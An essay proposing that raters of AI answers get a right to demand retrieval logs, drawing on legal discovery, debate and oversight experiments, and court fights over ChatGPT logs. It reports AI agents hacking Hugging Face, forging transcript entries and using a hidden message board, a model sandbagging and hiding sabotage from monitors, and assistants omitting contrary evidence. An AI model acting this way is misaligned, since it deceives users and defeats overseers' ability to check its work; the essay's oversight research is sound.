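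Under an American statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, a federal court can order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign case. In 2004 the Supreme Court held in *Intel v. AMD* that the evidence need not be obtainable under the foreign country's rules. If the valve maker's contract laboratory is in Ohio, the injured German worker can ask a federal judge there for the laboratory's 40 emails about failed tests, including ones that no German judge would have ordered the company to produce. The American judge can refuse if the request looks like a way around German limits. DLA Piper reports that claimants abroad increasingly use documents from American lawsuits, including material that lost its confidentiality at trial.

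## What raters of AI answers can inspect today

A rater who suspects that an AI assistant left something out of an answer cannot ask a judge to order its disclosure. Raters normally work from the answer and whatever evidence the developer displays with it. The assistant leaves a much fuller record, and courts and outside investigators have gained access to parts of it.

Suppose a factory manager asks an assistant whether a valve is safe at its rated pressure. The assistant runs five searches, opens 12 pages and answers that it is, quoting four supporting pages. One of the eight pages it doesn't quote is a regulator's notice about cracked castings. The *retrieval record* is the log of what the assistant searched for, opened, read and cited while preparing the answer. The assistant may also make other *tool calls* (requests to outside software) and write out its reasoning before it answers.

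| Record | In the example | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Passages cited | Four accurate quotations | Users and raters |
| Pages opened | 12, including the notice | The developer, and sometimes users, as a list of sources |
| Search queries | Five | The developer, and sometimes users |
| Other tool calls | A pressure calculation | The developer, and often companies that build products on the model |
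| Written reasoning | Several pages of notes | The developer, while users may get a summary |

Products differ in what they show, and a developer can show its raters more than it shows the public. The manager's answer would look sound to anyone who saw only the first row.

### Accurate quotations that mislead

DeepMind built GopherCite in 2022 as an early attempt to make answers easy to check (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). The system sent the question to Google Search and showed the results to a language model, which wrote an answer followed by a quotation from one of the pages. The software could block any quotation that did not match the page word for word.

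Raters saw two answers to each question, each with a quotation. They marked whether each answer was a reasonable reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they chose the answer they preferred. DeepMind trained a second model on these choices to predict raters' preferences, and used its predictions to train GopherCite.

Raters judged the answers both reasonable and supported for 80 percent of factual questions and 67 percent of questions that needed an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90 and 80 percent. But Menick and colleagues cautioned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", and that the model could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. They did not try to guarantee that a quotation reflected the model's real reason for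 its answer.

GopherCite wrote many candidate answers, each based on a single page, and displayed only the one that a preference model scored highest. If a candidate based on the regulator's notice had scored lower, no rater would have known about it.

Reading more pages does not solve this, because it also raises the chance of finding a sentence that seems to support a false answer. If one page in ten contains such a sentence, an assistant has a 10 percent chance of finding one by reading one page, 65 percent by reading 10, and 96 percent by reading 30. Farina and colleagues found that human senders, too, could mislead receivers with accurate evidence once they had plenty to choose from.

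### What audits measure

Newer AI research assistants search for longer and write reports with many citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) audited several of them, along with search engines that write answers. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent across the systems, and the sources they listed did not support many of their statements. On debated questions, the systems often gave confident, one-sided answers. The research assistants were less overconfident but still very one-sided.

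Checking an answer for omissions is harder than checking its citations, just as the recall of a document search is harder to measure than its precision. The valve answer would score 100 percent for citation accuracy even though it omits the notice. An auditor who has only the answer and its sources also cannot tell whether the assistant never found the notice or read it and left it out.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method that does use internal records. The method collects everything an AI agent received, which may include the results of many searches, and everything the agent wrote. It then checks whether the inputs support each sentence and whether the agent attached the right citations. Because the check starts from the agent's sentences, it would probably not flag a notice that the agent never mentioned. It also assumes that the inputs represent their sources accurately.

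*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a log of actions is not enough either. It recommends that developers link every important claim to specific evidence, show contradictions instead of smoothing them over, and make checking easy. For the valve answer, a log listing 12 web addresses would prove that the assistant opened the notice, but a rater would still have to read the pages to learn that one of them mattered.

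### One adviser or two

Menick and colleagues suggested *debate* as a possible remedy for misleading quotations. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In debate experiments, the judge is a person or model doing a rater's job.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with human debaters. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that they could not read. Sometimes two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers. At other times, in an arrangement called *consultancy*, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debaters and advisers could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could see up to about 1.8 percent of an average story in each round.

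Judges chose correctly 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time with a single adviser. With a single adviser, 52 percent of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, 46 percent of their mistakes happened because the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. An opponent who has read everything can therefore correct many omissions, but only by doing the job well.

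Judges also had to decide when they had heard enough. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds they asked for. A well-calibrated judge who is 80 percent sure can expect a score of −0.72 before the charge for rounds, and one who is 90 percent sure can expect −0.47. Going from 80 to 90 percent is therefore worth about five extra rounds. The charge works like a simple proportionality rule, and judges sometimes stopped too soon. In a third of their mistakes in debates, they ended after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer their final reasoning.

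Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. The next year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported better results with AI debaters on the same kind of task. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent after a debate, and AI judges improved from 48 to 76 percent.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the experiments to tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. On those tasks, AI judges did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. When there was a text, debate helped judges less than reading it themselves. That favors giving raters the source itself when it is short enough to read, and otherwise using an opponent to find the important passages.

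### Newer results

Later experiments tested real-world claims, on which judges already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The table gives human judges' accuracy, with before and after figures where the experiment measured both.

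| Experiment | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 80% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped people in both of the newer experiments, while a single adviser did not. But judges in the last experiment had two answers to choose from, so 57.6 percent is only a little better than guessing. Averaging several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

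Debate helped AI judges less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. This matters because developers increasingly use models as raters.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports experiments on code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. When the critic was no better than the judge, debate had no effect, and the judge checked claims much less often after a critic had spoken. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

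Debate between models is not always the best format either. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), having two models work through their disagreement step by step beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but did worse for stronger ones.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that, outside the laboratory, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the single-adviser position. The experiments make this position look worse than it usually is, because the adviser has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Still, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI advisers persuaded people who were initially unsure about equally well of true and false claims. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident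 of the truth.

### When both sides miss the same thing

In these experiments, one side always defended the correct answer. Outside the laboratory, an assistant and its opponent may both be wrong, particularly if they are copies of the same model, as the debaters were in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose an assistant and its opponent each miss an important contrary page on 20 percent of questions. If their failures are unrelated, both miss it on 4 percent of questions, so the opponent catches 80 percent of the assistant's omissions. Now suppose they use the same search engine, which fails to return the page to either of them on 15 percent of questions. If each still misses the page on 20 percent of questions overall, both miss it on about 15 percent, and the opponent catches only about a quarter of the omissions.

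The opponent does much better with pages that the assistant opened and ignored, if it can see the retrieval record. It does not have to find the regulator's notice again, because the record lists it. But it may dismiss the notice for the same bad reason the assistant did. A different model or a human specialist would be less likely to do so.

Panels of similar judges have a related weakness. When Carro and colleagues had such panels discuss a question, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answers more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

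### ChatGPT logs in court

The largest forced disclosure of AI records so far came in copyright lawsuits that *The New York Times*, other news organizations and authors brought against OpenAI. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the news organizations asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs out of tens of billions. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal identifiers removed, and the news organizations accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the 20 million by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

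Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. Wang reasoned that conversations without copied text were also relevant. OpenAI claimed *fair use*, a defense that depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals, and ordinary conversations could help show whether they do. Stein accepted that users had a real interest in privacy, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifiers and an existing confidentiality order protected it well enough. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

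The plaintiffs had good reason to want the whole sample. If one conversation in 10,000 reproduces a news article and the 20 million are a random sample, they contain about 2,000 of these, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4 percent of its true value. A keyword search might return 1,500, but nobody could tell from those how many it had missed. It would also miss conversations in which someone used ChatGPT instead of reading the newspaper but the answer copied none of the article's words.

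In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

Preserving evidence also caused a dispute, because for part of 2025 a court order made OpenAI keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including private ones. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that Judge Wang ended the general duty in October 2025, but that the logs already saved stayed available and OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the *Times* had flagged.

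In July 2026 the news organizations asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denied breaking a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. The sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

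### What outside investigators received

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders examine a different kind of record. In July, AI agents it was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

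For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied a broader set, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

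The investigators, who had requested the records, then ran a recall test on the broader set. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, which OpenAI's search terms had not filtered, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimated that they had covered a little over 90 percent of the activity itself.

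The investigators still could not query the main model involved or look through OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked entries by making one command look like another. These fakes were small, obvious tests, but a successful forgery might not be visible. Before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained administrator access to systems that held it, so the investigators could not rule out deletions, though they thought significant ones unlikely.

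The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators caught those agents making errors and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. A comment on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and said investigators should have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigations that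 also trace misbehavior to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from companies that make general-purpose models, and fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not give raters this right.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

The reasoning a model writes before answering could be the most useful record for a rater. If the assistant had written "the notice would confuse the user, leave it out", the rater would not need to guess why the notice was missing. But a model can also leave such remarks out of its reasoning.

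OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported lower *monitorability* than for GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that others were less able to detect misbehavior by reading the model's reasoning. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra was better at controlling what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage.

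OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also says that it found no evidence of hidden codes in the reasoning, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still monitors complete records of the model's work internally, including its reasoning. Raters should probably treat reasoning the way courts treat a party's own account of its conduct. An admission in the reasoning is strong evidence, but the absence of any mention of the notice proves little.

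Search queries and page visits are better evidence of what an assistant did if the search service logs them itself. The assistant has much less opportunity to alter a log on another company's server than a transcript stored where its own commands run.

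## A right for AI raters to demand records

A reliable log of an assistant's searches would be of little use to raters who could not demand to see it. A *production right* would let them demand an assistant's retrieval records, with a consequence if the records are missing or incomplete. Engineers have built some parts of this right, and researchers have proposed others.

| Step | Legal device it copies | Most likely failure | Status |
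|---|---|---|---|
| Log outside the assistant's control | Litigation hold | Records that nobody creates | Partly built |
| List of contrary sources the assistant read | English duty to disclose known adverse documents | So many entries that they bury the rater | New |
| Requests by the rater or a second model | Request for production | Requests too vague to bite | Proposed for debates between models |
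| List of anything withheld, with reasons | Privilege log | Privacy claims used as cover | New |
| Private checking by a trusted reviewer | In camera review | More disputes than the reviewer can read | Used in one investigation, new for raters |
| Budget for inspection | Proportionality | Too few inspections to matter | Proposed in research on audits |
| Score penalty for gaps | Sanctions for hiding evidence | A penalty too small or too rare | Tried on coding errors, new for omissions |

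The steps marked "new", and the combination of all seven, are original suggestions that nobody seems to have tested.

### One answer, from log to penalty

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant whether a drug prevents heart attacks in people over 75. The assistant opens eight studies, two of which found no benefit. It answers that the drug works and cites three favorable studies. It also cites one of the two contrary studies, a trial of 200 patients that it calls too small to settle the question, but leaves out the other, a trial of 9,000 patients. Every quotation is accurate, and mentioning the small trial makes the answer look balanced.

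The search service, which the assistant cannot edit, has logged each query, the results it returned and the full text of each page it delivered. A list of web addresses would not be enough, because pages change and an address does not prove what text reached the model. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that, as legal evidence, even a tamper-proof record proves nothing about a finding unless it captures the events and relations on which the finding depends.

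According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a cybersecurity center at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that AI systems cannot tamper with. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes one design, and Microsoft already offers audit logs for its Copilot assistant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also recording rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions, and letting users inspect the record.

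A log cannot help if the assistant never searches or the developer leaves entries out. Strauss, Yang and colleagues examined about 14,000 search assistants' answers from March and April 2025 in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025). They found no record of a search for 24 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 34 percent of those from Google's Gemini. GPT-4o's logs seemed to list only the pages it cited, so they would have left out the 9,000-patient trial. Newer products may behave differently, but raters should treat a factual claim with no logged source as unsupported. Strauss and colleagues want developers to provide a standard trace of every retrieval step.

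Next, the assistant must list every source it opened that counts against its answer, with a sentence on what the source found and why the answer still stands. If it lists both contrary trials, the rater sees the problem at once. This duty is easier to define than the English one because the log shows which sources the assistant knew about. Some systems already come close. One research pipeline described in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* keeps a numbered registry of every web address that its component agents verified, but the registry alone does not show a rater which sources disagree with the report.

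If the assistant loses points for omissions but not for extra entries, training will favor long lists. Eight entries are manageable, but the 9,000-patient trial would be hard to find among 200. The rule could therefore allow five entries, ranked by importance, and count it as an omission if the assistant lists a weaker trial instead of a stronger one. How the records are displayed also matters. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that picks out the important pages an agent visited and opens them as the agent saw them, with its searches and filters in place. In a study with 14 people, the tool significantly reduced the time and effort they needed to check an agent's work. By contrast, one participant in the user study for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) complained of mainly having to check the whole record themselves.

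Suppose the assistant lists only the small trial. The rater could then ask for every page the assistant opened that reports heart attacks in patients over 75, whether or not it cited the page. This is better than asking for "all relevant sources", which would let the assistant decide what is relevant, because anyone can compare the reply with the log. The rater is also better off than the valve plaintiff, because the log gives the titles of all eight studies.

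A rater without medical training might still not know which title matters. A second model could read all eight studies and make requests for the rater. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a similar proposal for debates by Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, in which one debater questions an earlier copy of the other while a human judge sees the answers. In a protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one model writes out a whole computation, its opponent points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. For the drug answer, the second model would give the rater one paragraph of the large trial to read.

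The developer may have good reasons to withhold part of a record, such as the doctor's notes on a patient or an article that the developer is not allowed to copy. *Authorization Architectures* warns that complete logs are valuable targets for attackers because they can include personal data and the agent's reasoning. The developer should list each item it withholds and give a specific reason. "Source 6, privacy" should not count as a reason, since a published trial reveals nothing about the doctor. If copyright prevents the developer from showing the article, the developer can still give its title and main result.

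If the rater doubts the reason, a trusted reviewer reads source 6 in private, reports that it is the large trial, and rules on whether the developer could withhold it. METR's investigators had a similar role when they examined OpenAI's records. The reviewer should also check a random sample of unchallenged claims, because raters will mostly challenge the ones that look odd.

Finally, the rater lowers the score for the misleading answer and subtracts a penalty for the incomplete list. The rater doesn't need to draw an adverse inference, because it can read the trial in the log.

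### How many answers to inspect

Inspecting every answer this closely would be expensive. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime to this kind of problem. Becker argued that an offender compares the gain from an offense with the chance and severity of punishment. For a model, the paper uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behavior more likely, without implying that the model consciously reasons about rewards.

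Suppose raters give an answer 0.2 points more, on average, when it leaves out a contrary source. A developer could measure this by having raters score the same answers with and without the source. Let r be the share of answers that someone inspects, d the share of omissions that an inspection catches, and P the penalty, which includes taking back the 0.2 points. Omitting the source stops paying when

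r × d × P > 0.2

If raters inspect 10 percent of answers and catch half the omissions in them, they catch 5 percent overall, and the penalty must exceed 0.2/0.05, or 4 points. A penalty that large may be impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. If the penalty cannot exceed 1 point, raters must inspect at least 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent, of answers.

| Answers inspected | Omissions caught per inspection | Penalty must exceed |
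|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 4 points |
| 40% | 50% | 1 point |
| 25% | 80% | 1 point |
| 100% | 30% | 0.67 points |

The last row describes a cheap automatic check of every answer. It misses most omissions but still deters them with a smaller penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about company audits. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80 percent of the faults in those, so one audit has a 32 percent chance of finding a given fault, and three audits have about a 69 percent chance. It recommends improving detection and choosing better targets rather than adding auditors.

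A large, rare penalty also makes training noisier. A 4-point penalty in 5 percent of cases and a 1-point penalty in 20 percent both subtract 0.2 points on average, but their standard deviations are 0.87 and 0.4 points. Training would need almost five times as many examples to learn equally well from the rare penalty. Penalizing honest answers by mistake also weakens deterrence. If inspectors penalize 5 percent of the complete lists they inspect, the penalty must exceed 0.2/(0.1 × 0.45), or about 4.4 points, at the 10 percent inspection rate.

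Finding out whether an assistant omits sources takes much less inspection than stopping it from doing so. Even if inspections catch only 5 percent of omissions, a developer has a 99 percent chance of catching at least one omission across 100 answers that omit sources. At that catch rate, though, the assistant would still gain from omissions on average.

A model inspecting the records might catch fewer than half of the flaws. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted single flaws in the work of AI research agents and tested whether model judges scored the original higher than the flawed copy. The best judge did so for 47.5 percent of flawed reports and 54.5 percent of flawed tool use. Having judges examine one step or passage at a time raised accuracy by as much as 34 points, though never above 57 percent. Later models may do better, and a judge looking specifically for omitted sources has an easier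 task than one asked for an overall score.

Agarwal and colleagues also identify a problem with severe penalties. If a second model earns rewards only for catching omissions, it finds fewer as the assistant improves, so it checks less, and omissions become worthwhile again. They suggest adjusting the rewards during training. In their experiment, one small model wrote programs and another looked for bugs. With adjusted rewards, the share of samples that were wrong programs fell from 62 to 29 percent, while fixed rewards left it at about 60 percent. They ran each method only once, and on a later test the improved model declined to answer much more often. Finding a bug by running a program is also easier than finding an omission by reading eight studies. A simpler remedy is to inspect a fixed random share of answers and to reward the second model partly for finding omissions that the developer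 planted.

### Whether intent should matter

American rule makers required intent for the most severe sanctions partly because a careless company may also lose documents that would have helped it. That reason does not apply to the drug answer. The 9,000-patient trial is still in the log, so nobody has to guess what it found, and an automatic deletion schedule cannot explain why the assistant left it off its list.

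The assistant does not control the log, so it is not to blame if the log is missing, and penalizing it would teach it nothing useful. The developer should drop that answer from training and count it as a failure in any published evaluation. This puts the risk on the only party that could have prevented the loss, as the Second Circuit wanted to do with careless companies in 2002.

The best argument for considering intent is that many omissions are probably mistakes. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), AI agents ran experiments to diagnose a fault. They came across evidence that distinguished the right diagnosis from its rivals in 91 percent of sessions, but chose the right diagnosis in only 30 percent of those sessions. One agent ran three experiments that all counted against its favored explanation, then ran 14 more and chose that explanation anyway. *DRNOISE* (2026) found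 that one plausible but false document could mislead research agents, sometimes after they had retrieved decisive evidence against it.

Training already lowers scores for mistakes, though, whether or not the assistant meant to make them, and a penalty for omissions can work the same way. Intent matters more when a developer is choosing a remedy, or when an outsider publicly accuses an assistant of hiding evidence. In those cases a pattern is more informative than a single omission. If an assistant leaves out 30 percent of the favorable studies it opens and 60 percent of the contrary ones, its selection of evidence is misleading, whatever the cause.

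### Whether inspection teaches an assistant not to look

An assistant that never opens the 9,000-patient trial has nothing to list, just as an English company has nothing to list from files it never reads. The assistant would not need to plan this, because if raters give lower scores to answers that mention contrary evidence, training will favor runs that happened to find less of it.

Economic theory supports the worry. In a model from *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021), transparency weakens a seller's incentive to gather information. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) concludes that the person who receives the information is better off when the sender can gather evidence secretly, because the sender is then tempted to look. A complete log shows every search, so the sender can't gather evidence secretly.

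Some assistants already search less when a user expects a certain answer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on invented questions with small sets of documents, sometimes adding a wrong guess from the user. The wrong guess lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points and the share of its runs in which the search results included contrary evidence by 41 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 15 points, though contrary evidence came up as often as before. Three larger Claude models hardly changed. The documents were only about 17 words long, so real searches may go differently.

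However, the assistant's sources are mostly public, unlike the valve maker's files, which no outsider can search. The developer can therefore run its own search on some questions and penalize the assistant for missing important studies. Suppose that opening and listing a contrary study lowers the assistant's rating by 0.1 points. If the developer checks 20 percent of answers and its search finds the missed study half the time, a penalty above 1 point removes the advantage of not looking.

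Raters can also reduce that 0.1-point cost by giving credit for candid lists. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) suggests another reason for giving credit when two assistants answer the same question. In its model, each sender's disclosure encourages the other's when concealing is costly, but discourages it when disclosing is costly.

Raters should reward what an answer does with the evidence, because rewarding an assistant just for opening contrary pages would not work. When Xiao and Yu gave models extra instructions, the models sometimes opened contrary evidence more often but became less accurate. Without an independent search, a right to demand records would probably make assistants even less likely to look for contrary evidence.

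### Whether a second model is really an opponent

A model from the same developer may make the same mistakes as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. A rival's model may help less than hoped, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges' errors were correlated across vendors and across two types of judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities increase.

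The developer's motives depend on what the scores are for. During training, the developer wants to find the assistant's faults and fix them, so a second model from the same developer can be a real opponent if it is rewarded for finding omissions and shares no memory with the assistant. In a published evaluation, the developer benefits from a lenient opponent, so a rival's model would be a better choice, though the rival may want its model to exaggerate the assistant's faults.

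*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a harder problem for debate, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so tangled that its opponent cannot find the flaw. An assistant could use a long statistical argument this way to defend leaving out the large trial. The duty to list sources avoids some of this difficulty, because the second model only has to show that the trial was in the log but not on the list.

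The developer can measure how well the opposing model finds omissions instead of arguing about its independence. If the developer plants 100 omissions and the opposing model finds 50, its true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent. If that rate later falls to 25 percent, the 1-point penalty would require inspecting 80 percent of answers instead of 40.

### How an assistant differs from a litigant

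This right is easier to enforce than discovery in some ways. The valve maker has 100,000 documents, but the assistant opened only eight studies, so a second model can read them all. A developer can also repeat the question with the search results in a different order to see whether the answer changes, whereas a court cannot rerun a lawsuit. Justice Scalia's objection to the 1993 disclosure rule does not apply, because an assistant has no lawyer with a duty to help it win.

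Other differences are unhelpful. A company faces a limited number of lawsuits, but an assistant may train on many thousands of inspected answers, and training can find loopholes that nobody anticipated. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reproduces an experiment in which researchers trained a model to conceal product defects from customers, then trained it on documents describing a monitor that read its reasoning. The model kept concealing the defects, but the monitor detected it much less often. Developers should therefore wait until the assistant has finished its answers, then randomly choose which ones to inspect.

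A rater also has less reason to persist than a plaintiff. The valve plaintiff could gain $3 million from the documents, while a rater earns the same whether or not they uncover the large trial. Deliberately omitting evidence from some tasks would show which raters ask useful questions.

The most serious difference from a civil court is that the same developer can train the assistant, keep the log, employ the raters and set the penalty. This matters less in training, because a developer that cheats makes its own product worse. For published scores, an outsider should hold a copy of the log and choose which answers to inspect.

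Some users also want one-sided answers. A student preparing for a debate may ask for the best case for the drug. The assistant should be free to leave out the 9,000-patient trial, as long as it says the answer presents only one side. The trial should still be on the list the rater sees.

### Testing the right against quotations alone

A test needs questions for which researchers already know what the evidence shows. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 questions from a benchmark built on systematic reviews of medical research, with 3,169 candidate studies. Each study has a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its result. The average score of all the candidate studies on a question is the standard for judging whether an assistant read a representative selection. The average score of the studies that agents read differed from this standard by about 0.17.

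In the first stage, an assistant answers all 200 questions. Researchers then make two versions of each answer. The sound version reports the most important contrary study that the assistant opened. The misleading version omits it from both the answer and the list of contrary sources, but the study stays in the log. Three groups of raters each see both versions of every answer, but no one rates both versions of the same answer. All raters get 15 minutes per answer and the same quotations. One group gets nothing more, another gets the production right and a second model to help, and the third gets an ordinary search engine. The third group is necessary because raters do not need the right if searching works as well.

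The main measure is the share of misleading answers a group rejects minus the share of sound answers it rejects, so a group cannot do well by distrusting everything. Suppose raters with quotations alone reject 30 percent of misleading answers, raters with the right to demand records reject 50 percent, and both reject 10 percent of sound ones. About 125 misleading and 125 sound answers per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Using 200 of each would leave some room for differences between raters. I would call the right a success if raters who have it score at least 20 points higher than each of the other two groups.

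Raters' own impressions are a weaker measure. In the *Atlas* (2026) study, reviewers of AI agents' work rated whether they "could tell which directions the agent considered but did not pursue". A rater who sees only favorable quotations might wrongly believe they could tell.

The second stage tests whether the right changes the assistant's behavior. Developers would train several copies on scores from raters who see only quotations, and several others on scores from raters who can demand records and impose the penalty. They would then test all the copies on new questions that nobody inspects, measuring how far each answer's conclusion is from the average of the candidate studies and how many of the available contrary studies each copy opened. The right works if the copies trained under it reach conclusions closer to that average and open at least as many contrary studies as the others. If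 they open fewer, inspection has taught them to avoid contrary studies.
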